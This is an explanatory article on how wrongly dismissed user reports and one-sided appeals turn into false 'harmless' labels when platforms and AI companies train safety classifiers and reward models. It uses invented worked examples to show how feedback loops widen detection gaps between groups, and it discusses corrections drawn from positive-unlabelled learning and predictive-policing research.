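# Training AI safety systems on user reports and appeals: how wrongly dismissed complaints become false labels, and how to find and correct them

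## How reports, appeals and ratings become training data

Online platforms and AI companies let users report harmful material, such as a threatening message, an impostor's account or a dangerous answer from a chatbot, and then decide whether it breaks their rules. They also use machine learning to find harmful material before anyone reports it. The models learn from examples labeled harmful or harmless, and past complaints, together with the decisions on them, are a large and cheap source of such examples. But some of those decisions are wrong. When a moderator dismisses a valid complaint, or the victim never makes one, a harmful message can enter the training data labeled as harmless, and the next model learns to miss similar messages.

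Most of what outsiders know about this loop in live systems comes from the companies' own descriptions, which tend to be short and written for users. Readers can learn from them what a company says it does, but they are weak evidence of how well the company does it.

### The models and their mistakes

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely content or conversations are to be harmful. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) gives the example of a hate-speech classifier that scores each post between 0 and 1. The platform might automatically remove everything above 0.99 and send posts between 0.8 and 0.99 to a human reviewer. A post that scores below 0.8 would then stay up unless somebody complained.

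A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier marks as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. People tend to notice when their posts are removed, while a missed threat may be known only to the person who received it.

How false labels affect a classifier depends on whether it is fine-tuned or prompted. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as prompted or fine-tuned versions of its Claude model. Fine-tuning adjusts the model itself using labelled examples, so false labels directly affect what it learns. A prompted classifier follows written instructions, so false labels would affect it only indirectly, for instance if engineers chose between two prompts by testing them on mislabelled examples.

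AI companies also train reward models, which learn to predict human judgments of AI outputs. Those judgments can come from users' thumbs up or thumbs down ratings. The developer then uses the reward model's scores to train the AI to produce more of whatever scores well. A complaint about a chatbot can therefore help train a classifier used to police conversations or a reward model that shapes the chatbot's own behaviour. Anthropic says it may update its reward models when its detection work finds harmful outputs.

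### One message, from report to retraining

Suppose a man sends a woman the message "Nice new front door." She moved house last week to get away from him, and she learns from the message that he has found the address. The words themselves are innocuous, and the platform's classifier scores the message at 0.05, so the platform delivers it.

A report is a user's complaint that a piece of content, an account or an AI output is harmful or breaks the rules. Many platforms call this a flag, which causes confusion because companies also use the word for alerts that their own software raises.

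Reports then go through triage, where software sorts and ranks them and may close some without a person seeing them. OpenAI, for example, says in *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* that automated systems and a trained team together review reports about ChatGPT content. If a platform ranks reports by the score of the same classifier that missed the message, hers goes to the bottom of the queue.

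A reviewer, human or AI, then applies the rules. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as a case where the company's technology may be unsure, because so much depends on the relationship between the people involved. Meta sends such posts to reviewers with the right language and subject expertise, and sometimes supplies extra context. A reviewer who sees one line about a front door and none of the history will probably find no violation and dismiss the report. A dismissed report is one that a person or a program closed without action. This one is also a wrongful dismissal, because the message did break the rules. If wrongful dismissals happen more often to reports that come from certain groups, or that concern harm to them, the platform has a dismissal bias. The affected group is the people whom a given kind of harm targets or falls on.

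Some weeks later, engineers assemble a dataset for the next classifier. Every item has a true label, which is whether the item is harmful under the rules, and a recorded label, which is the label stored in the dataset. If the engineers use the reviewer's decision as the recorded label, the front-door message is recorded as "harmless" although its true label is "harmful". Retraining on this data pushes the new model further toward giving such messages a low score.

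Recorded labels can change even when the content stays the same. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples used for the estimate.

### Four fates of a harmful item

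The woman's message reached a reviewer, but many harmful items never reach one. The label each of those items can receive depends on how far it got.

| What happened to the harmful item | What the platform has on file | Label the item can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reported it | No complaint and no decision | None, or "harmless" if engineers treat unreported content as acceptable |
| Software closed the report | A complaint and an automatic decision | None, or "harmless" |
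| A reviewer dismissed the report | A complaint and a considered decision | "Harmless", or none if the team discards dismissed reports |
| A reviewer upheld the report | A complaint and an enforcement action | "Harmful", unless a later appeal reverses it |

An item without a trustworthy judgment is unlabelled. Treating it as harmless is a separate choice that is easy to make by accident. A script that writes 1 for everything the platform removed and 0 for everything else gives the first three rows of the table the same false label.

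The share of truly harmful items that end up recorded as harmful is the capture rate:

capture rate = reporting rate × review rate × uphold rate

In an invented example, recipients report 200 of 1,000 abusive messages. Software closes 80 of those reports, and reviewers examine the other 120 and uphold 90. The capture rate is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.75, or 9%. Of the 910 messages missed, 800 were never reported (under-reporting), software wrongly dismissed reports of 80, and reviewers wrongly dismissed reports of 30. A platform that re-examined only its reviewers' decisions would find at most 30 of the 910. The formula covers only user reports, so any harmful messages that a classifier finds by itself would be additional.

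### Who gets to appeal

Appeals are the usual remedy for a wrong decision, and the two main kinds shift the training data in opposite directions. According to TSPA's *User Appeals*, the most common kind is the author appeal, in which the person responsible for the penalised content or account asks the platform to reverse its action. Some platforms also accept reporter appeals, in which the person who complained asks the platform to reconsider, usually because it took no action. A weaker variant is the disagreement report, which lets a user register an objection without any promise of another review.

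A successful appeal by an author corrects a false positive by changing the recorded label from "harmful" to "harmless", while a successful appeal by a reporter corrects a false negative by changing it from "harmless" to "harmful". A platform that accepts appeals only from authors and trains on the outcomes therefore receives corrections in only one direction, and each of them trains the next classifier to remove less. Some of these corrections will be mistaken, as when a harasser persuades a reviewer to restore a real threat.

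The more basic asymmetry is that the appeals process corrects a label only when someone contests the decision and gets it overturned. An unchallenged dismissal looks the same in the data whether the reporter agreed with it, never heard about it or gave up. TSPA notes that users put off by a complicated process often doubt that anyone will listen to their arguments, and that appeal reviews commonly use the same tools as the original review and sometimes add little or no new information. A second reviewer who sees the same single line about a front door will probably reach the same answer, so even a failed reporter appeal is weak evidence that the message was harmless. The remaining check is an audit sample, in which the company draws items at random and judges them afresh, regardless of its earlier decisions.

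Reporters cannot contest a decision they never receive. Under OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, people the company has acted against can appeal, while reporters will hear about any enforcement "as appropriate". In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form and published the results in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Its researchers sent 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT output from the account of a fictitious 13-year-old in Ireland. They got one reply in two weeks, and it did not identify the report it answered. The test was very small, and silence does not prove that OpenAI dismissed the other 19 reports, but the researchers received no decision they could appeal.

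### What companies say they train on

Roblox, the children's gaming platform, is unusually explicit about where its training examples come from. When a review overturns a moderation decision, Roblox adds the example to its dataset "to help our system get it right next time". These look like author appeals, because the appeals Roblox describes come from users its systems have penalised for their own behaviour. Other examples come from abuse reports, though Roblox does not say whether a moderator must first uphold the report. The dataset also includes examples hand-picked by its policy experts, cases where the model's prediction was uncertain, attacks by test teams and synthetic text.

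Roblox checks its labels by sending the same examples to several people and looking for at least 80% agreement. Agreement shows that reviewers are consistent, but five reviewers who all lack the context of the front-door message can all agree on the wrong label. Roblox also tests reviewers against the experts' hand-picked set, which is a better safeguard for the kinds of harm the experts thought to include. It then splits its labelled data into training and test sets. In any pipeline that does this, a false label can end up in the test set too, where a classifier that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

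Meta (2022) explains that one model predicts whether content breaks the rules, a separate system acts on the prediction or sends the content to reviewers, and the technology "can learn from each human decision". Read literally, that includes decisions to leave a post up. YouTube says that human reviews continuously supply most of its systems with millions of data points, and Google, its owner, writes in its *Transparency Report* that reviewers' decisions on automatically flagged content train its systems further. An older YouTube explainer, with figures from late 2020, comes closest to addressing dismissals. In it, YouTube shows reviewers removing content or keeping it live and says that "data inputs" train the automated systems, but doesn't specify whether a decision to keep a video counts as an example of harmless content.

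These accounts all assume human reviewers, but Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would give more enforcement work to advanced AI systems and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models. People will keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. An AI assistant can already take reports of problematic content, so software may soon both receive and review complaints.

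Meta says its new systems caught twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as its review teams in early tests, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If that holds for other harms, the recorded labels should improve. But Meta does not say what it will train the new systems on once human decisions become scarcer. TSPA warns that training a biased model on its own outputs as labels can make it more confident in its bias.

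AI companies draw this training data from conversations and ratings. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists several separate grounds for using a consumer's chats, including the user's permission and a thumbs up or thumbs down rating. Another ground is that the conversation was flagged for safety review, in which case Anthropic may use it to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage policy. Anthropic does not train on business customers' conversations by default, but according to *Is my data used for model training?*, a rating lets it store the whole conversation for up to five years and use it in training.

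OpenAI has a similar rule. *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that a thumbs up or down allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that trained teams review users' feedback on the Gemini assistant, and that the company uses that feedback to develop machine learning and to detect unsafe requests and responses. Google also lists "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as one of its purposes for processing Gemini data.

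None of the three explains in these documents how a click becomes a label. A thumbs down can mean that an answer was dangerous or that it was dull. Anthropic, for example, lets users report harmful output with the same button they use to complain about quality, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

Training data need not come from complaints. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built an earlier moderation classifier. The company drew text from its live traffic, partly at random and partly by picking items that the current model scored high or was unsure about. Annotators then labelled the text under written instructions and auditors checked their work, so no label came from a user's failure to report something or a moderator's dismissal of a complaint.

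The method is inefficient for rare harms. Self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of the sampled prompts, so random sampling alone would need about 2,500 prompts to find one case, which is much of the reason to use user reports. The method can also miss harmful messages that the current model scores low, because a message scored at 0.05, for example, can enter the training set only through the random portion of the sample.

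### What they do not disclose

No company says in these documents whether it stores dismissed reports as negatives (examples of harmless content). OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that human reviewers may find that an automatically flagged conversation "can be dismissed or deprioritized", and OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company closes user reports when it finds no violation. OpenAI does not say what it does with the data from either kind of case.

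A company might use dismissed reports as training data because a classifier needs negative examples, and the most instructive ones are items that looked suspicious but turned out to be fine, which is how items in dismissed reports appear. But TSPA tells practitioners that user reports are a less reliable source of labels than trained moderators, partly because people file false reports to harass others. A careful team might therefore relabel reported items from scratch or leave the dismissed ones out. An outsider cannot tell which of these a given company does.

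The companies also don't say whether they treat an automatic closure as a judgment, whether they use unreported content as examples of harmless content, or whether a reporter's successful appeal changes the label or only removes the post. They publish more about wrongful removals and bans than about wrongly dismissed reports. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram, but gives no matching rate for valid reports that it dismissed. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 42,000 successful appeals by banned users in the first half of 2026, but has no entry for user reports closed without action.

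## What a wrongly dismissed report does to a classifier

How much harm a wrongful dismissal does depends on how a company turns reports into training data, which companies don't disclose. In the crudest design, engineers label every message with an upheld report as harmful and every other message as harmless. In a more careful design, they train only on messages that a reviewer has judged. The same reviewing mistakes cause different faults in the two classifiers. The companies' descriptions don't include the figures needed to measure either fault, but an invented example shows how each arises.

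### Two groups and one threshold

Groups A and B each receive 1,000 abusive messages. The capture rate c is the reporting rate r times the review rate v times the uphold rate u. For group A, these rates are 40%, 80% and 90%, so c = 0.288. For group B, they are 20%, 50% and 60%, so c = 0.06.

| What happened to the abusive message | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reported it | 600 | 800 |
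| Software closed the report | 80 | 100 |
| A reviewer dismissed the report | 32 | 40 |
| A reviewer upheld the report | 288 | 60 |

These rates are not extreme. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) cites a figure from the regulator Ofcom that only 20% of UK internet users in 2023 had reported the last harmful content they came across. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) estimates that moderators of 97 popular Reddit communities removed 4.86% of the comments that broke widely shared norms in 2016–17, and 10.54% in December 2020. Those figures count removals for any reason, so the share caught through user reports alone was no higher. They also depend on outside annotators' judgments, and some of the communities allow content that the annotators counted as violations.

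Now take a type of message, x, that is truly abusive with probability p(x). In the crude design, a message of this type gets the label "harmful" only if it is abusive and the platform also captures it. The probability of that label is therefore

P(recorded as harmful | x) = c × p(x)

A classifier learns to predict the recorded label, so its score approaches this product. Elkan and Noto proved this in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008) for datasets in which only some positive examples are labelled, provided that every positive example has the same chance of being labelled. The example assumes an equal chance within each group. Statisticians call c the labelling frequency, as in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024). *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) describes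 treating the unlabelled examples as negatives as a normal first step in this field. It is a mistake to stop there and read the scores as probabilities of harm.

A type of message that is abusive 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.288, or about 0.26, when it is aimed at A, and 0.9 × 0.06, or 0.054, when it is aimed at B. With a threshold of 0.2, the classifier flags these messages when they are aimed at A but misses all abuse aimed at B, however blatant, because no message to B can score above 0.06.

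Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would catch the message to B, but it would also flag any message to A with more than about a 17% chance of being abusive. Sorting messages by score for human review has the same problem, because a message to A that is 21% likely to be abusive ranks just above one to B that is certain to be. Engineers often discard most of the harmless examples to balance the training data, as Park and colleagues did when they trained on equal numbers of removed and remaining Reddit comments. Balancing raises the scores but doesn't change their order, so abusive messages to B would still rank below some messages to A that are probably harmless.

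### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if reviewers never uphold a report about a harmless message. In practice they sometimes do, and even a tiny error rate matters because there are so many harmless messages. If B also received 99,000 harmless messages and the platform wrongly recorded 0.1% of them as harmful, B's "harmful" examples would be 60 real cases and 99 false ones. The scores would barely change, since each harmless type would gain only 0.001, but the positive examples would mislead anyone who read them about what abuse of B looks like.

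It also requires c to be the same for every kind of abuse within a group, which is the less realistic assumption. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that the labelled examples may be the more obvious ones. On Reddit, moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove inflammatory political claims and misogynistic or vulgar slurs. Suppose the capture rate within B is 0.15 for crude insults and 0.01 for veiled threats like the front-door message. A message that is certainly a veiled threat then scores 0.01, while one with only a 10% chance of being a crude insult scores 0.015, so the classifier ranks them in the wrong order. With a constant c, it would at least rank messages to B correctly.

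A and B get different scores only if the classifier can also tell their messages apart, by language, dialect, topic or the slurs in them. If it cannot, it learns the average capture rate, 0.174, and the 90% type scores about 0.157 for both groups. At a threshold of 0.2, the classifier then misses the abuse of A as well.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied the medical version of this problem, in which developers label untested patients as healthy and doctors test some groups less than others. They proved that unequal testing creates no gap in how well the model ranks patients if the groups do not differ in their recorded features or in how those features relate to disease. In simulations where the features did differ, under-testing the higher-risk group produced a large gap, while under-testing the lower-risk group left a gap of at most 0.01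 in ranking accuracy within groups. If the same holds for moderation, the worst case is a platform that misses abuse of the people who receive most of it.

These medical results concern ranking, and a platform that acts at a fixed threshold can fail both groups equally without any ranking gap. The simulations also used clear definitions of risk, which a moderation team lacks. But Chang and colleagues did find unequal testing in real records from a Boston hospital, where doctors ordered several common tests less often for Black patients than for white patients. This alone doesn't establish that Black patients with the same risk went untested.

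### Silence, automatic closure and dismissal

In the design that trains only on reviewed messages, unreported messages and automatic closures supply no labels. Reviewers label real abuse harmful 90% of the time for A and 60% for B. If harmless messages of a given type are as likely to reach reviewers as abusive ones, the type that is abusive 90% of the time now scores 0.81 for A and 0.54 for B, and the threshold of 0.2 catches both. A threshold of 0.6 would still miss B's.

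The next table shows what causes B's false labels under each design, and by what factor each cause lowers B's score below A's.

| Cause | False labels, all other messages recorded as harmless | Effect on the gap | False labels, reviewed messages only | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 800 | 2 times | 0 | None |
| Automatic closure | 100 | 1.6 times | 0 | None |
| Wrongful dismissal | 40 | 1.5 times | 40 | 1.5 times |
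| Together | 940 | 4.8 times | 40 | 1.5 times |

In the crude design, wrongful dismissals account for only 4% of B's false labels, yet they widen the gap almost as much as automatic closures do. The rates multiply, so a stage that handles few messages can still widen the gap a lot. For the same reason, raising any two of B's three rates to A's level would still leave the 90% type below 0.2.

Missing reports matter most where victims are least able to complain. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) argues that reports from victims of child sexual abuse will almost certainly give highly biased data, and that the bias will pass into the labels and the model. The paper bases this on the nature of the crime and does not measure a capture rate, but r is unlikely to be high when the victim is a child under an abuser's control.

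Pinterest has used something close to the careful design. VentureBeat's *Pinterest details the AI that powers its content moderation* describes a system trained on millions of human-reviewed posts, some taken from user reports and others selected by a model. The model's selections include some posts that nobody reported, but a model can still miss harms that it scores low.

### The selective labels problem

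Training only on reviewed messages replaces false labels with missing ones. For B, this design leaves 900 of the 1,000 abusive messages unlabeled, and there is no reason to think they resemble the 100 labeled ones. Recipients might report insults from strangers but not threats from a former partner, in which case the training data would contain many insults and almost no such threats.

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their example of bail decisions, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, so the known outcomes depend on the judges' decisions and do not represent all defendants. A model trained on these outcomes has to extrapolate to everyone else, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that the extrapolation will not necessarily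 be correct. Chang and colleagues explain that medical developers usually justify labelling untested patients as healthy by arguing that a model trained on tested patients alone may apply only to that small fraction.

Moderation labels are less reliable than bail labels. A released defendant either appears in court or doesn't, so the outcome gives a reliable label. When a reviewer dismisses a report, the platform has only an opinion about the message, and in B's case that opinion is wrong for 40% of the abusive messages examined.

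The woman who reported the front-door message knew the history behind it, but the classifier has only the words. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the general case, in which whoever decides what gets labelled has information the algorithm lacks. For certain measures of error, the data then give only a range for the algorithm's performance. An exact figure requires assuming both that items with the same recorded features are equally likely to be harmful whether or not they were labelled, and that every kind of item has some chance of being labelled. Messages that only the recipient can recognise as threats violate the first assumption, and kinds of abuse that nobody reports violate the second.

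### Dismissed reports as hard negatives

A hard negative is a harmless example that closely resembles a harmful one. A model trained without such examples may flag a question about how to respond to a threat. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a safety classifier with publicly available weights, is trained on harmful prompts paired with harmless ones on the same topic and in similar words, so that the writer's intent is the main difference left to learn. Its training data also includes 7,685 counterexamples meant to reduce false positives.

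Dismissed reports can give a classifier hard negatives, meaning harmless items that resemble abuse, without extra labeling. On Wykop.pl, a Polish social site, users report 30,000 to 60,000 items a month, and panels of five moderators find that 49% of them comply with the rules, according to *BAN-PL* (2023). That is roughly 15,000 to 29,000 items a month that could be used as hard negatives. If moderators wrongly dismissed any of those reports, the classifier would be trained on real abuse labeled as harmless.

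The usual training method makes such an error damaging. Many classifiers minimise a loss called cross-entropy, which *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) uses for its safety classifier. In a simple yes-or-no classifier, each example pushes the model's raw output down with a force equal to the score minus the label. If the model scores a threat at 0.9 but the data record it as 0, the force is 0.9. For the front-door message, which scored 0.05, a false label gives a force of 0.05. A false label therefore pushes the output down eighteen times as hard for the threat the model had recognised as for the one it already missed.

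Engineers may also repeat hard negatives in the training data to give them more weight. If they count every dismissed report ten times in the reviewed-only design, the score of the 90% type falls from 0.81 to about 0.30 for A and from 0.54 to about 0.11 for B. At the threshold of 0.2, the classifier again catches the abuse of A and misses the abuse of B, even though it trained only on human judgments.

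The best measurements of this kind of error come from search engines, where developers train a model to tell relevant passages from similar but irrelevant ones. Many of the passages treated as irrelevant were never labelled. *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022) cites an earlier finding that 70% of the top-ranked passages in one test on a widely used dataset, MS MARCO, were relevant. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, describes training on such false labels as penalizing the model for correct predictions.

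Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used language models to look for such errors and found at least one in more than half of MS MARCO's training examples. When they corrected the labels across seven datasets, a small search model's average score on unfamiliar test collections rose from 0.425 to 0.445 on a scale from 0 to 1, a modest gain given how common the errors were. The search errors came mostly from passages that nobody had labelled, whereas wrongful dismissals may cluster in reports of abuse aimed at one group. If they do, an average over all messages would understate the harm to that group.

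### Testing on the same labels

A classifier with these faults can pass its tests, because engineers usually take the test set from the same records as the training set. Suppose a perfect detector of B's abuse flags all 1,000 abusive messages and nothing else, but the records mark only 60 of them as harmful. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are labeled harmful, would appear to be 6%. A model that reproduced the platform's past decisions would score 100% while finding only 60 of the 1,000 abusive messages.

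The faulty classifier from the crude design looks better than the perfect one. If it catches all of A's abuse and none of B's, it finds 288 of the 348 messages recorded as harmful, or 83%. Engineers who break the results down by group will notice that it misses all 60 of B's recorded cases, but they will not see the 940 unrecorded ones. The scores will also look accurate, because about 5.4% of the messages to B that score 0.054 are labeled "harmful".

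Testing only on reviewed messages reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The perfect detector then appears to have 90% precision for A and 60% for B. A team could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the detector flags too many messages to B, and raise B's threshold.

In an older example, *TrollSpot*, Li, Gharibshah and colleagues (2018) used reports as ground truth, with no reviewer involved. They collected 7 million comments from the commenting service Disqus and looked for misbehaving users. To guard against accidental clicks, they counted a comment as reported only if it had at least three reports. They treated users with no reported comments as benign, which covered 86% of users, including any whose comments had each drawn only one or two reports. In the main test, on 200 users with at least 32 reported comments each and 200 benign users, the classifier ranked a misbehaving user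 above a benign one about 90% of the time.

The classifier's results were weakest for spam, where the labels confirmed only 59% of the accounts it identified. Li and colleagues examined the 12 apparent false positives and found that at least one was clearly a spammer, who had posted the same comment three times under one article and five times under another. Other users often did not report spam that contained no insults or swearing. Li and colleagues concluded that their classifier might be more accurate than its results suggested. One confirmed case is weak evidence for that, but it is the kind of error we would expect from these labels.

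Online games show the same pattern. *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (2023) found that other players had never reported a substantial number of the players its model flagged. If reports were the ground truth, each of those flags would count as a false positive. But the flags don't prove abuse either, so the finding doesn't show whether the model or the reports are right.

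Reports and verdicts are fair test labels for a model meant only to predict reviewers' decisions. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (2014) used over 10 million reports from the game League of Legends, where a crowd judged reported players, and its stated aim was to predict the crowd's decisions. The problem arises when a company presents such a model as a detector of harm.

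User reports can fall after a classifier launches because there is less harmful content or because users have given up reporting. Pinterest said that reports of policy violations per view had fallen by 52% since it introduced its new classifiers, and VentureBeat puts the fall in self-harm reports at 80%, but these figures don't show how much of the fall came from each cause.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system with data collected under the old one. More data of the same kind will not help. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups comes from biased labels or a real difference in health. A platform that relies on its own records sees 288 abusive messages to A and 60 to B, and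 may conclude that B receives about a fifth as much abuse. Only fresh judgments on an audit sample, made with enough context to recognise the abuse, could show that the two groups receive the same amount.

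## How the error carries over from one training round to the next

A platform uses the classifier it has just trained to help collect its next batch of reports, and those reports come from people who remember what happened to their last one. Besides putting one false label in the data, a wrongful dismissal can therefore lower the chance that the platform captures the next harmful message sent to the same group.

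The error can carry over through three feedback loops. The classifier's scores may decide which reports a person reviews, a reporter's past dismissals may reduce the weight of their later reports, and people whose complaints fail may stop complaining. To see how fast each loop works, we extend the A and B example by two more rounds of collecting reports, labelling them and retraining. Each group again receives 1,000 abusive messages per round, and reviewers still uphold 90% of the reports they read from A and 60% of those they read from B. The example leaves out reports about harmless messages and runs one loop at a time.

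### Review by score

In the first round, reviewers read 320 reports from A and 100 from B. Suppose they can read only 420 reports a round, and the platform now sorts the queue by the new classifier's scores. If all the reported abuse is of the type that scores 0.26 for A and 0.054 for B, the 400 reports from A go ahead of the 200 from B. Reviewers then read all of A's reports and only 20 of B's.

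B's capture rate drops from 6% to 1.2% while A's rises from 28.8% to 36%, so A's rate goes from 4.8 times B's to 30 times. Nothing changes in the third round, because reviewers already read everything from A and the same 20 places are left over. With enough reviewers for all 600 reports, the order of the queue wouldn't matter and A's rate would be 3 times B's.

Automation can also have the opposite effect. If the classifier removed all of A's abuse before delivery, A's members would have nothing to report, and reviewers could read all 200 reports from B. B's capture rate would double to 12%. But if the platform records its automatic removals as harmful, all of A's abuse would be labeled correctly, which is 8.3 times B's share, so B would be further behind A than in the first round.

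### Reporter records

Platforms have good reason to distrust some reporters. *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I Have Sent?* (2023) describes groups that mass-report content they dislike to silence others, and reporters who distort the information they send. Some platforms make this easier by hiding heavily reported content until a moderator reviews it. An obvious defence is a reputation score that gives more weight to people whose earlier reports the platform upheld. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring platforms to suspend people who often submit manifestly unfounded complaints.

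Suppose a report's chance of review equals the share of the reporter's past reports that succeeded, and everyone's record matches their group's average. In the first round, 72% of A's reports and 30% of B's succeeded, so these become the second-round review rates. The third-round review rates are 64.8% and 18%. A's capture rate rises from 4.8 times B's in the first round to 7.2 times in the second and 10.8 times in the third. This ratio keeps growing by half each round because the difference in uphold rates applies again each time.

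This growth depends on whether the score counts automatic closures against the reporter. If it counts only the reports that a reviewer has read, the review rates become 90% and 60% and stay there, and the gap stays at 4.5 times. No reviewer has judged an automatically closed report, so a platform that counts the closure against the reporter is treating its own shortage of reviewers as evidence that the reporter is unreliable.

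Even a score based only on reviewed reports can be unfair to people who report a kind of harm that reviewers rarely recognise. In *Management of Police Misconduct Investigations*, Ba, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) found that Philadelphia's police department upheld none of the public's civil rights allegations between 2015 and 2020. They think it highly unlikely that all of them were invalid. Under a reputation system, someone who complained only about discrimination would have had a score of zero, however truthful they were.

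### Discouragement

The third loop lowers the reporting rate. Let d be the share of people who stop reporting after a report fails. A report succeeds with probability v × u, so the reporting rate in the next round is

r(next) = r × [1 − d × (1 − v × u)]

If d is one half, A loses 14% of its reporters each round and B loses 35%. The table shows A's capture rate and then B's under each loop, with the ratio between them in brackets.

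| Loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by score, 420 reviews a round | 28.8%, 6.0% (4.8) | 36.0%, 1.2% (30) | 36.0%, 1.2% (30) |
| Reporter records, automatic closures counted | 28.8%, 6.0% (4.8) | 25.9%, 3.6% (7.2) | 23.3%, 2.2% (10.8) |
| Discouragement, half drop out | 28.8%, 6.0% (4.8) | 24.8%, 3.9% (6.4) | 21.3%, 2.5% (8.4) |

Under the last two loops, both capture rates fall, so the difference between them shrinks in percentage points even as their ratio grows. With discouragement, the difference shrinks from 22.8 points to 18.8. A team that tracked the difference might think B was catching up.

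### When the gap grows, stays level or shrinks

The ratio grows when a round cuts B's capture rate by a larger proportion than A's. Discouragement has this effect only if people report less after their reports fail and B's reports fail more often than A's. If both groups' reports succeeded equally often, their reporting rates would fall by the same proportion and the ratio would not change.

New users can also keep the gap steady. If they replaced half of each group every round and reported at the original rates, the gap from discouragement would level off at about 5.7 times. To shrink the gap, the platform needs something that doesn't depend on the previous round's decisions, such as more reviewers or random selection. If it chose half of the 420 reports it reviews at random from the queue and the rest by score, the gap in the second round would be 7.5 times rather than 30 times.

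If the classifier trains only on reviewed messages, none of these loops changes how often reviewers uphold a report, so the type that is abusive 90% of the time still scores 0.54 for B. But the loops do reduce the number of examples. Under review by score, B supplies 20 reviewed messages in the second round instead of 100, and the classifier will probably learn less about the variety of B's abuse from the smaller set.

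The effect's direction is easier to predict than its size, which is sensitive to the drop-out rate, the review rule and user turnover. On a real platform, all three would be unknown at first.

### Simulated loops

The theory is most developed for predictive policing, where software uses crime records to decide where officers patrol, and the patrols then produce more crime records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, North and South, each represented by a colour. Each morning the department draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

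If the crime rates are equal, the department never learns this, because the urn settles on a random split whose odds depend only on how many balls of each colour it started with. If it started with one of each, every split is equally likely. If instead the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in North and an 11% chance in South, the department eventually sends every patrol to South.

Ensign and colleagues call crimes that officers find on patrol "discovered" incidents, and crimes that residents call in "reported" incidents. Reported incidents enter the data from both neighbourhoods wherever the officer went, which weakens the runaway effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose the crime rates are 10% in North and 20% in South, residents report crime at the same rates, and the department gives both kinds of incident equal weight. Let x be North's long-run share of the balls. It has to equal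 North's share of the new balls:

x = (0.1x + 0.1) / [0.1x + 0.2(1 − x) + 0.3]

This simplifies to x² − 4x + 1 = 0, so x is about 0.268. North has a third of the crime and gets 27% of the patrols, but it would get none without the reports.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model on estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, comparing the two areas with the most recorded incidents. The top area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it received all of them when the model used only incidents discovered by patrols. Adding reports with equal weight brought the share closer to 56.7% but did not fully correct it.

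The correction is to discard some of the discovered incidents and keep all the reported ones. If police go to North 90% of the time, the department drops 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in South. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to interview. The method requires no change to the prediction software. In 300 simulated years of PredPol, a commercial policing program, the corrected predictions fluctuated around the true ratio.

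In moderation, a user's report resembles a call from a resident, but it becomes a "harmful" label only if somebody reviews it, and the classifier may determine whether that happens. An upheld report is thus partly a discovered incident. The matching correction would weight each upheld report by one over its chance of review. In the second round of review by score, B's 12 upheld reports would count ten times each, giving 120 against A's 360 and reducing the ratio between A and B from 30 to 1 to 3 to 1. This works only if reviewers picked B's 20 reports at random from the 200. It also doesn't correct for unequal reporting or for reviewers wrongly dismissing reports.

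The original correction is similarly limited because it assumes residents report crime in proportion to how much occurs. Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail if they don't.

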